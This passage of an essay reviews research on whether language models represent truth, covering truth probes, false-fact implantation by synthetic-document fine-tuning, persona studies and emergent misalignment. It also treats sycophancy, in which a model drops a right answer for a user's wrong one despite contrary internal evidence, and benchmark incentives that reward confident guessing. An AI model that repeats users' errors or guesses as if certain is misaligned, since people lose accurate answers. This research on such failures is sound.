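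The usual way to measure a preference is to compare the probability of the right answer with that of one wrong answer, but this exaggerates it. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 156 and there are ten wrong answers that a random error could produce. A model might learn that half of all answers are wrong without learning which wrong answer goes with this problem. It would then give 156 a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05. In the comparison 156 wins by ten to one, although the model gives wrong answers as much probability as right ones. Krestnikov therefore added up all the wrong answers that the error generator could produce:

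share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)).

In the example, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5, which correctly shows no preference.

The largest of the four main models had 86 million parameters. Its results against random errors were:

| Measure | Result | Excess over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer's share against all possible errors | 59.0% | 9.0 points |
| Right answer's share against the one error in the training text | 77.6% | 27.6 points |
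| How often the right answer beats that error | 87.4% | 37.4 points |

The pairwise measures therefore overstate the preference by a factor of three or four. The corrected preference is modest but appears real, because a second set of problems gave 59.4%. The three smaller models showed no preference on the main text, partly because they spread probability over answers that had never appeared.

Against a consistent false rule, the four models favoured the right answer in 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs. The false rule's answers were slightly shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities, so these figures don't show that the models preferred the false rule. When Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%. The models had learned both rules. When the false rule supplied 60% of the answers, the model favoured it in 72% of pairs, and when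 it supplied 80%, in 90% of pairs.

Krestnikov got a similar result with Wikipedia after replacing names throughout half the text according to a fixed scheme, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on the mixture preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. Like the renaming of three Australian cities, this consistent swap preserves the relations between the words, so little in the text favors one version over the other.

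One exception was a false rule that added a constant to the first product in a calculation and left the remaining steps correct. The right answer's share against this rule was 55.6% in the largest model and higher in the smallest. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so it isn't yet clear which consistent errors a model will avoid.

An earlier version of the paper argued that models favour truth because a true system is simpler to describe than a false one. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference grows with the complexity of the false system, because it came from the flawed pairwise comparison. What seems to matter is whether a model can predict the errors. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the right answer's share was about 55% to 57% when the errors were random. It fell to about 43% to 45% when a digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared.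 (The right answer still had a higher probability than the particular wrong answer that the digit selected, and the models may just have become less certain of it.)

Krestnikov concludes that in these settings training provides no inherent "truth compass". This counts against the third premise, because widely shared errors, unlike slips of the pen, are usually consistent. Physicists who believed in the aether, for example, made the same claims about it and drew the same conclusions. However, nothing else in the training text contradicted the experiment's false rules, whereas someone who multiplied wrongly in ordinary life would soon have receipts that didn't add up. Krestnikov tried one variant with a chain of checks, which helped the right answers against a consistent false rule, but only by the pairwise measure. The experiment shows that a true answer gets no advantage merely from being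 true, but not what happens when other evidence in the text supports it.

### What people believed in Darwin's time

A model that separates truth from belief must be able to represent that someone believes something false. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models acknowledge such beliefs in conversation. In its prompts, a user says they hold a false belief, for example that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and then asks the model whether they hold it. The correct answer is yes, but models of the time got such questions right only 54.4% of the time. They did better, at 80.7%, when the belief was someone else's. These results cover only what models said about beliefs, so they don't show whether the models represented the claims as true.

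Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked inside Llama 3.3 70B while it played 15 historical personas, ten of them real people such as Darwin and five typical of their era. For each persona, they wrote 120 claims that are false today but that the person would probably have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." They compared these with 120 false claims on the same topics that the person would also have rejected. All the claims are false, so a difference between the two groups should reflect what people believed.

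The researchers gave models personas in several ways. The simplest was a prompt describing the character. In persona fine-tuning, they trained the model on 300 questions and answers in character. A more thorough method, character training, also taught it to prefer in-character answers and to describe itself as the character. For comparison, they trained a model on harmful material such as bad medical advice. Such training is known to make models behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

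A truth probe then scored the false claims on a scale where known falsehoods average 0 and known truths average 1. Sturgeon and colleagues also had the model assert a false claim, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded how often it stood by the claim. Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

| Training | Rise in truth-probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
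|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Training that produced broad misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't a direct comparison, because it concerns different falsehoods. The +0.28 is for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible for them.

Persona fine-tuning changed what the model said far more than it changed the model's truth signal. The model gave the character's identity in 98.4% of its answers to questions about details such as its name and birthplace. But on the truth signal, outdated claims that people believed in the character's era scored only 0.43, compared with 0.86 for claims that were accepted then and are still true. The model stood by 64.9% of the claims that are still true, and it often withdrew the outdated ones while staying in character.

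The role had some effect on the truth signal. With the lighter methods, scores fell for both groups of false claims, but they fell less for claims the era believed. This happened for all 15 personas with prompting and with persona fine-tuning. Character training had a stronger effect. It made the model 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern truths and lowered its probe scores for truths the era rejected.

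Sturgeon and colleagues then trained a second probe to separate claims that people in a past era believed from claims they rejected, using only claims that are false today. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (a cosine of −0.003). This is limited evidence that the model distinguishes truth from past belief, because most unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and the researchers had chosen the two groups to be equally false. The truth probe's scores are better evidence. It scored wrongly believed claims close to rejected ones, and well below claims that were accepted then and are still true. So the model has information about what people in the past believed, but that information doesn't make the truth probe score their false beliefs as true.

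This seems to rule out the crudest version of the popularity theory, on which the truth signal marks anything that many people have ever asserted. But the researchers warn that their probes may track a statement's coherence, or its likelihood of appearing in text, instead of its truth. Llama's training text includes a lot of modern writing, where most mentions of the aether treat it as a mistake. So a probe that measured how readily a well-informed modern writer would assert a claim could have given similar scores.

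### Implanting a false fact

Another way to test the third premise is to change the texts while the facts stay the same. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this for 24 false claims, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents that took it for granted. For example, they used news articles and textbook passages in which bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B on each set of documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

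For most claims, the model did much more than repeat the false statement. It used the false temperature when asked to write code for a smart oven. It usually kept to the false claim when the researchers told it that its training had included something false and asked what it "actually" believed, and when a second model argued against it for four turns. Letting another model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference. One of its chains of reasoning included the common advice of 350°F but still ended with 450°F.

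The truth signal changed as well. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary facts and applied it to the altered model. Except for the most absurd claims, the probe tended to classify the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false. Only the documents' description of cakes had changed, so if the signal tracked the world, we would hope to see the opposite.

Slocum and colleagues also looked for subtler signs of the truth in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in it and trained probes specifically to tell the false ones from genuine knowledge. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training and three of the five about events that its training text could have covered. Even the successful probes may have detected something other than disbelief. One of them relied partly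 on how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than web pages usually do.

The inverse cube law was much harder to implant. A model trained on it used the law to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Ordinary training text contains a vast amount of physics that conflicts with the law, so this result suggests that a claim's poor fit with everything else a model has learned can outweigh thousands of documents that assert it. This kind of resistance was missing from Krestnikov's experiment, where nothing else conflicted with the false rule. It is less clear that the resistance comes from the facts about gravity, because ordinary training text also states the correct law repeatedly.

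Slocum and colleagues found that a persuasive prompt, without any fine-tuning, could also reverse how an ordinary truth probe classified a claim, though the model then abandoned the claim under pressure. Their prompt tried to convince the model that the claim was true, while Sturgeon and colleagues asked the model to speak as Darwin. This difference may explain why the role-playing prompts had only small effects. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on documents about many false facts so that it would adopt whichever ones a prompt listed. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the model still backed down when someone challenged it over several turns.

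### Truth, or what experts now accept

These results could mean that models represent truth separately from belief, though imperfectly. They could also mean that models separate what present-day experts and reference works accept from everything else that people have believed. We can call this second interpretation the present-consensus reading. On either reading, a model could label the 10% myth as false even though it is popular, and treat the aether as a belief that Victorian physicists held and we don't.

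Several researchers describe their own results in ways closer to the second reading. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the "truth" that models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that truth probes capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts. If models reject myths that are more common than their corrections, agreement with a simple majority can't fully explain what they encode as truth, but agreement with a majority of the sources they have learned to treat as reliable might.

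The present-consensus reading currently has the better case. It explains why a consistent set of false documents can reverse a model's truth signal, and it doesn't assume that the model has a special ability to identify truth independently of what the texts say. The strongest evidence against it is that models resist absurd claims, which suggests that truth signals also depend on how claims fit together. This dependence could in principle lead a model to a truth that experts had missed, but in the experiments so far, the truths that models held on to were ones experts already accepted.

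The historical-persona study can't decide the matter, because the "true" claims in it are the ones that people accept now. A model trained only on old text might. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters, TypewriterLM, on about 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Researchers could train a truth probe on it using claims on which experts in 1913 and experts today agree. They could then apply the probe to pairs of claims that experts in 1913 rejected, one of them true and the other false. For example, most geologists then thought that continents stay where they are, although people had already noticed the matching coastlines and fossils on the two sides of the Atlantic. A suitable pair would be "Africa and South America have moved apart" and "Africa and South America have moved closer together". The result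 to look at is

d = average score of the rejected truths − average score of the rejected falsehoods.

d should be close to zero if the signal follows the consensus of the period, and clearly positive if it follows the facts as far as the evidence in the text allows. The two claims in each pair would need to be equally rare in the training text, or a few early supporters of the true one could make d positive.

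Both a positive d and a d of zero could be misread. Modern information can leak into old text through additions such as library stamps and later prefaces, which would make d positive for the wrong reason. Talkie-1930, another historical model, correctly identified the American president of 1936, six years after its cutoff. A d of zero would be hard to interpret because TypewriterLM may be too weak to combine the evidence. It answered 43.3% of questions on an easy school science test, compared with 77.4% for the modern Qwen3-4B.

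Researchers could avoid the leak by using implanted documents to run the test with the two towns that every guidebook puts 50 kilometres apart, although the train timetables imply 80. A truth signal that favoured 80 would give the third premise the support it needs. If the signal favoured 50 in a model that could easily work out the distance from a timetable, the present-consensus reading would be very hard to reject.

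## What a model needs besides a world model for its statements to track the facts

Even if this test showed that a model's truth signal favoured 80 kilometres, the model might still tell a traveller that the towns are 50 kilometres apart. The argument's fourth premise is that a model's statements follow from its internal states about the world, but other influences can determine the output even when those states are accurate.

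Role-play is one reason a model's statements may not track the facts. In the historical-persona study, a Llama model in character asserted outdated claims that a truth probe scored well below accepted truths. This is harmless if the user asked for a historical character. Sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its answers to the user's opinions, is more serious. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) cites Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in many commercial assistants and traced it partly to human raters who reward agreement.

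Tran's own experiments tested the effect of a user's objection separately from the effect of an answer the user suggests. After a model answered a short factual question, the user asked again, agreed, objected, or suggested a particular answer, right or wrong. The models' answers mostly followed the user's suggestion. Suggesting the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did, and suggesting a plausible wrong one turned many right answers wrong. An objection with no alternative, such as "I think that's wrong", made answers unstable but hardly ever corrected them.

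Tran also asked one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether its current answer was true, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". When the model had dropped a right answer for the user's wrong one, this probability fell by 0.85 on average, to an average of at most 0.15. It barely changed when the user supplied the right answer, so the user's objection alone doesn't explain the drop. The model was apparently repeating the user's answer while still having information that counted against that answer.

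### Why training rewards guessing

In role-play and sycophancy, something overrides information the model has. Models also give specific answers when they have no relevant information. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

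Pretraining explains part of this. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model which fits its training text well will make certain errors even if the text contains none. They compare generating statements with a simpler task, telling true statements from false ones. Let V be the set of plausible true statements and E the set of plausible false ones. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E. The test for this simpler task consists half of true statements and half of randomly chosen false ones. Then

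error rate of the output ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and is usually small after pretraining.

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text. Ignoring leap years, there is one true statement about it and 364 false ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. The true statement makes up half the test, so the error rate on the test is 1/2. Here δ is zero, and the output's error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. This fits a direct count, since 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

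A language model also has trouble with facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. A better world model wouldn't help, because nothing else about a person implies their birthday.

The model could still answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think models rarely do because developers tune them to do well on tests that give this answer no credit. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each knows 60 of the answers and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One answers every question, and the other says "I don't know" to the 40 it doesn't know.

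| | Answers everything | Declines when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 64 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 36 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 64 | 60 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 28 | 60 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 9 points | −260 | 60 |

If false statements aren't penalized, the model that makes 36 of them gets the higher score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for declining to answer, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

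They propose that tests state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, the expected score for giving it is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and answering pays only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

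This argument about incentives doesn't establish how much of any particular model's guessing comes from the tests, but it does make guessing look avoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more pessimistic result by Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. That result doesn't force any model to guess, because a model that declines to answer makes no false statement. The SHS paper also cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their own answers are right.

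### How often leading models guess

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. Its main score deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. At launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to answer correctly. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. In November the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm's figures from late October were 50% for Claude Opus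 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates are shares of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. If a model got 60 questions out of 100 right, a rate of 59% would mean about 24 false answers, and a rate of 4% would mean one or two. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

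Gemini 4 Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' general index of ability, partly because it gave fewer false answers (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Two models of similar general ability can therefore differ more than tenfold in how often they guess. The difference probably comes from how their developers trained them to respond when unsure, rather than from how well they represent the world.

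### The charge of bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't need to. In 2024 Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense. Their argument applies to its true statements as well as its false ones, because it concerns how the program produces them.

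"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes two kinds of bullshit. *Hard* bullshit involves an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, as when a student bluffs about a book he hasn't read. *Soft* bullshit requires only indifference to truth. The paper argues that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind whether or not it has intentions, because without intentions it doesn't intend to convey truths, and any intentions it does have come from its design, which aims at convincing text.

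Two later papers blame training on human ratings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduced an index of indifference to truth and found that such training was associated with more indifference, and in particular with more statements that are true but misleading. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that the ratings reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, so "truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in the reward pushes the model towards truth. That claim is too strong, because raters can recognise some errors, and models with post-training repeat fewer popular misconceptions than base models do.

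Routledge (2025) replies in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* that bullshit requires an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script doesn't care whether the lines are true, but nobody would call this bullshitting. Routledge also argues that a model can track truth indirectly. A compass responds only to a magnetic field, yet it helps people find north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true.

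Near the magnetic pole, a compass can point far from true north, and a model can go wrong in a similar way on subjects where most writers are mistaken. The comparison also shows what is wrong with the argument about intentions. A compass has no intentions, so by that argument it is indifferent to where north is, but its needle still depends on the direction of the field. Users need a model's statements to depend on the facts, and the model's attitude to those facts matters much less. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) similarly argues that the trouble with a false answer is that the relevant fact had no route to affect it, and that the remedy is "a route, not a better attitude".

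### When the world changes

Suppose the Australian Parliament moved the capital from Canberra to Dalgety next year. A model that finished training this year would still output "Canberra" when asked for the capital. That answer might follow from internal states that were accurate when training ended, but it would be false after the move. The model tracks Australia's choice of capital only up to the end of its training.

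Reynolds distinguishes two ways facts can constrain a model's statements. In one, the model inherits the constraint from its training text. Editors, teachers and surveyors corrected many errors in that text before the model was trained on it, and the model can preserve the effects of their corrections. This ties its statements to the facts only if people were correcting the text against the facts. Propagandists also correct one another, but they do it to match the party line, and a model trained on their writing would inherit that constraint instead.

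The other is live correction, which requires a route by which a new discrepancy can change what the system now produces. Reynolds counts as part of the system the network, the prompt and any records, tools, sensors or human reviewers that can affect the answer. Live correction is a separate matter from whether a model's words refer to anything. Bender and Koller's octopus and Mandelkern and Linzen's Izzy support opposite views about reference, but neither could learn of a mistake unless a message about it arrived by cable or on the screen.

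Reynolds argues that a route must have five features to correct errors. A chatbot with web search could supply them in the example of the new capital:

1. *Access*: news of the move reaches the system, because the search engine has indexed it.
2. *Detectability*: the system registers that the news conflicts with its draft answer, "Canberra".
3. *Independence*: the source doesn't merely repeat the model's own error, as a page written by the same model might.
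4. *Attribution*: the conflict is specific enough to show that the name of the capital needs changing.
5. *Uptake*: the answer changes to "Dalgety" in time to be of use.

The features must all belong to one connected route, and above a bare minimum each is a matter of degree. In Reynolds's example, a thermometer has a separate monitor that correctly warns when the thermometer drifts, but everyone ignores the warnings. This arrangement has the first four features but not uptake. Independence is the easiest feature to overestimate. Asking a second model to check the first helps little if both make the same mistakes, just as extra witnesses add little if they all read the same clock.

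A correction may also be short-lived. If a user shows the chatbot an announcement of the move, the chatbot may answer correctly for the rest of that conversation. Unless the system stores the correction, the next user will get "Canberra" again.

### Which errors each route should reduce

Reynolds's account implies that adding a route should help only with tasks that need that route:

| Route | Errors it should reduce | Errors it should leave |
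|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from records | Outdated facts, invented quotations and references | Errors about things nobody has recorded |
| Measurement | Wrong values for present conditions, such as a patient's temperature | Errors that only a document could correct |
| Running code | Wrong calculations, programs that fail their tests | Errors in the data, faults the tests miss |
| Human ratings | Unhelpful or unsuitable answers, factual errors that raters can check | Factual errors that raters share or can't detect |

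Sampling several answers from the same model and keeping the most common one should reduce inconsistency, but it can't correct an error that most of the samples share. Giving a model photographs should help it recognise objects without making it much better at measuring things precisely.

Tran's experiments fit the prediction about retrieval. Qwen2.5-7B gave 81 wrong answers that persisted after one request to answer again. Further requests corrected two of them, and starting a new chat or offering the option to abstain corrected none. Supplying a retrieved sentence that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of such persistent errors, compared with at most 12% for a sentence that didn't. Reynolds calls retrieval "decorative" when it runs without supplying the relevant fact, but in Tran's experiments it could also do harm. Across four models, sentences without the answer made wrong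 up to 70% of answers that had been right.

But almost any theory would predict that giving a model the answer helps. The models also accepted wrong answers from users, so correcting a mistake depended on the source being right, and a bad source would have introduced errors.

Reynolds proposes a more demanding experiment with two sets of medical questions. Doctors could answer one set from published guidelines, but would need a current measurement or observation of a particular patient to answer the other. Retrieval should help mainly with the guideline questions, and a measuring tool mainly with the others. If retrieval alone helped equally with both sets, that would count against the framework.

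A simpler theory, that a system does better when it has the relevant information, might make the same prediction. Reynolds therefore proposes a further test, in which researchers would describe a system's routes in advance and then predict how it would perform with untried combinations of routes and tasks. The framework would fail if a measure of the information supplied, also fixed in advance, predicted the results equally well. Nobody has yet run these tests on real systems, and Reynolds's simulations only check whether the proposed analysis could detect an advantage if there were one. For now, the framework is a plausible way to sort errors, and its predictions could turn out to be wrong.

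### Ratings and checkers

The five features help explain why training on checkable results differs from training on human ratings. Raters' approval is itself a fact that a model can track very accurately, and tracking it too well results in sycophancy.

When a computer runs a model's code against a set of tests during training, the tests don't depend on the model's opinion, any failure reaches the training process, and training then makes similar mistakes less likely. All five features can be present in this kind of training, as long as the tests cover what matters.

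After training, the model keeps the effects of these corrections, but the checker no longer runs unless someone attaches it again. A model that has learned arithmetic this way may add up a shop's accounts correctly, but it can't tell whether today's takings were entered correctly. So training on checkable results gives a model better inherited constraints than ratings do on the subjects the checker covers, but it doesn't provide live correction.

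### Proofs that nobody had written

Checkers work best in mathematics, which is also the hardest case to explain for the view that language models only echo shared experience. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), together with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

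In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. A bounded linear operator is a kind of function that sends each point of a space to a point in the same space. The question was whether every such operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space, a standard kind of space, maps some smaller closed subspace into itself, other than the one containing only zero. The answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument, which constructs an operator with no such subspace. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer checks.

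Some mathematicians may well have expected these results, but neither had been proved before 2026, so the training text contained no accepted answer for a model to match. Correlation with shared experience therefore can't explain why these statements are true or how the models reached them.

A model that finds long proofs must have some way of choosing promising steps. Any proof that Lean accepts is correct, even if a model with no grasp of mathematics produced it at random, but random search wouldn't find a long proof. If a proof takes 200 steps, with only ten plausible choices at each, there are 10^200 sequences to try, far more than any computer could check. We can't tell from the model's success which internal states guided its choices, or whether they amount to a world model of the mathematics.

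The models did learn their axioms, definitions and methods from people, which is a better objection. The proofs therefore don't show a model working independently of what people have written. But human mathematicians also learn their methods from others, and the proofs still refute the view that models *only* repeat what people have written, because the models used it to reach truths it doesn't contain.

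We can't apply the usual test for tracking here, because a mathematical truth couldn't have been different. We can instead ask whether the same procedure would have accepted a proof of something false. With Lean it almost certainly wouldn't, because Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the original problem, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different statement.

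Lean can do all this without contact with the physical world. Reynolds notes that proof and formal checking can correct errors without access to empirical facts, so success in mathematics is little evidence that a model is reliable on birthdays or drug doses. OpenAI published its proof in October, and the next month GPT-6.2 Astra gave a false answer to 59% of the factual questions it failed to get right. A model could propose a new law of gravity, and Lean could confirm that planets obeying the law would move in ellipses, but someone would still have to observe real planets to find out whether they obey it.
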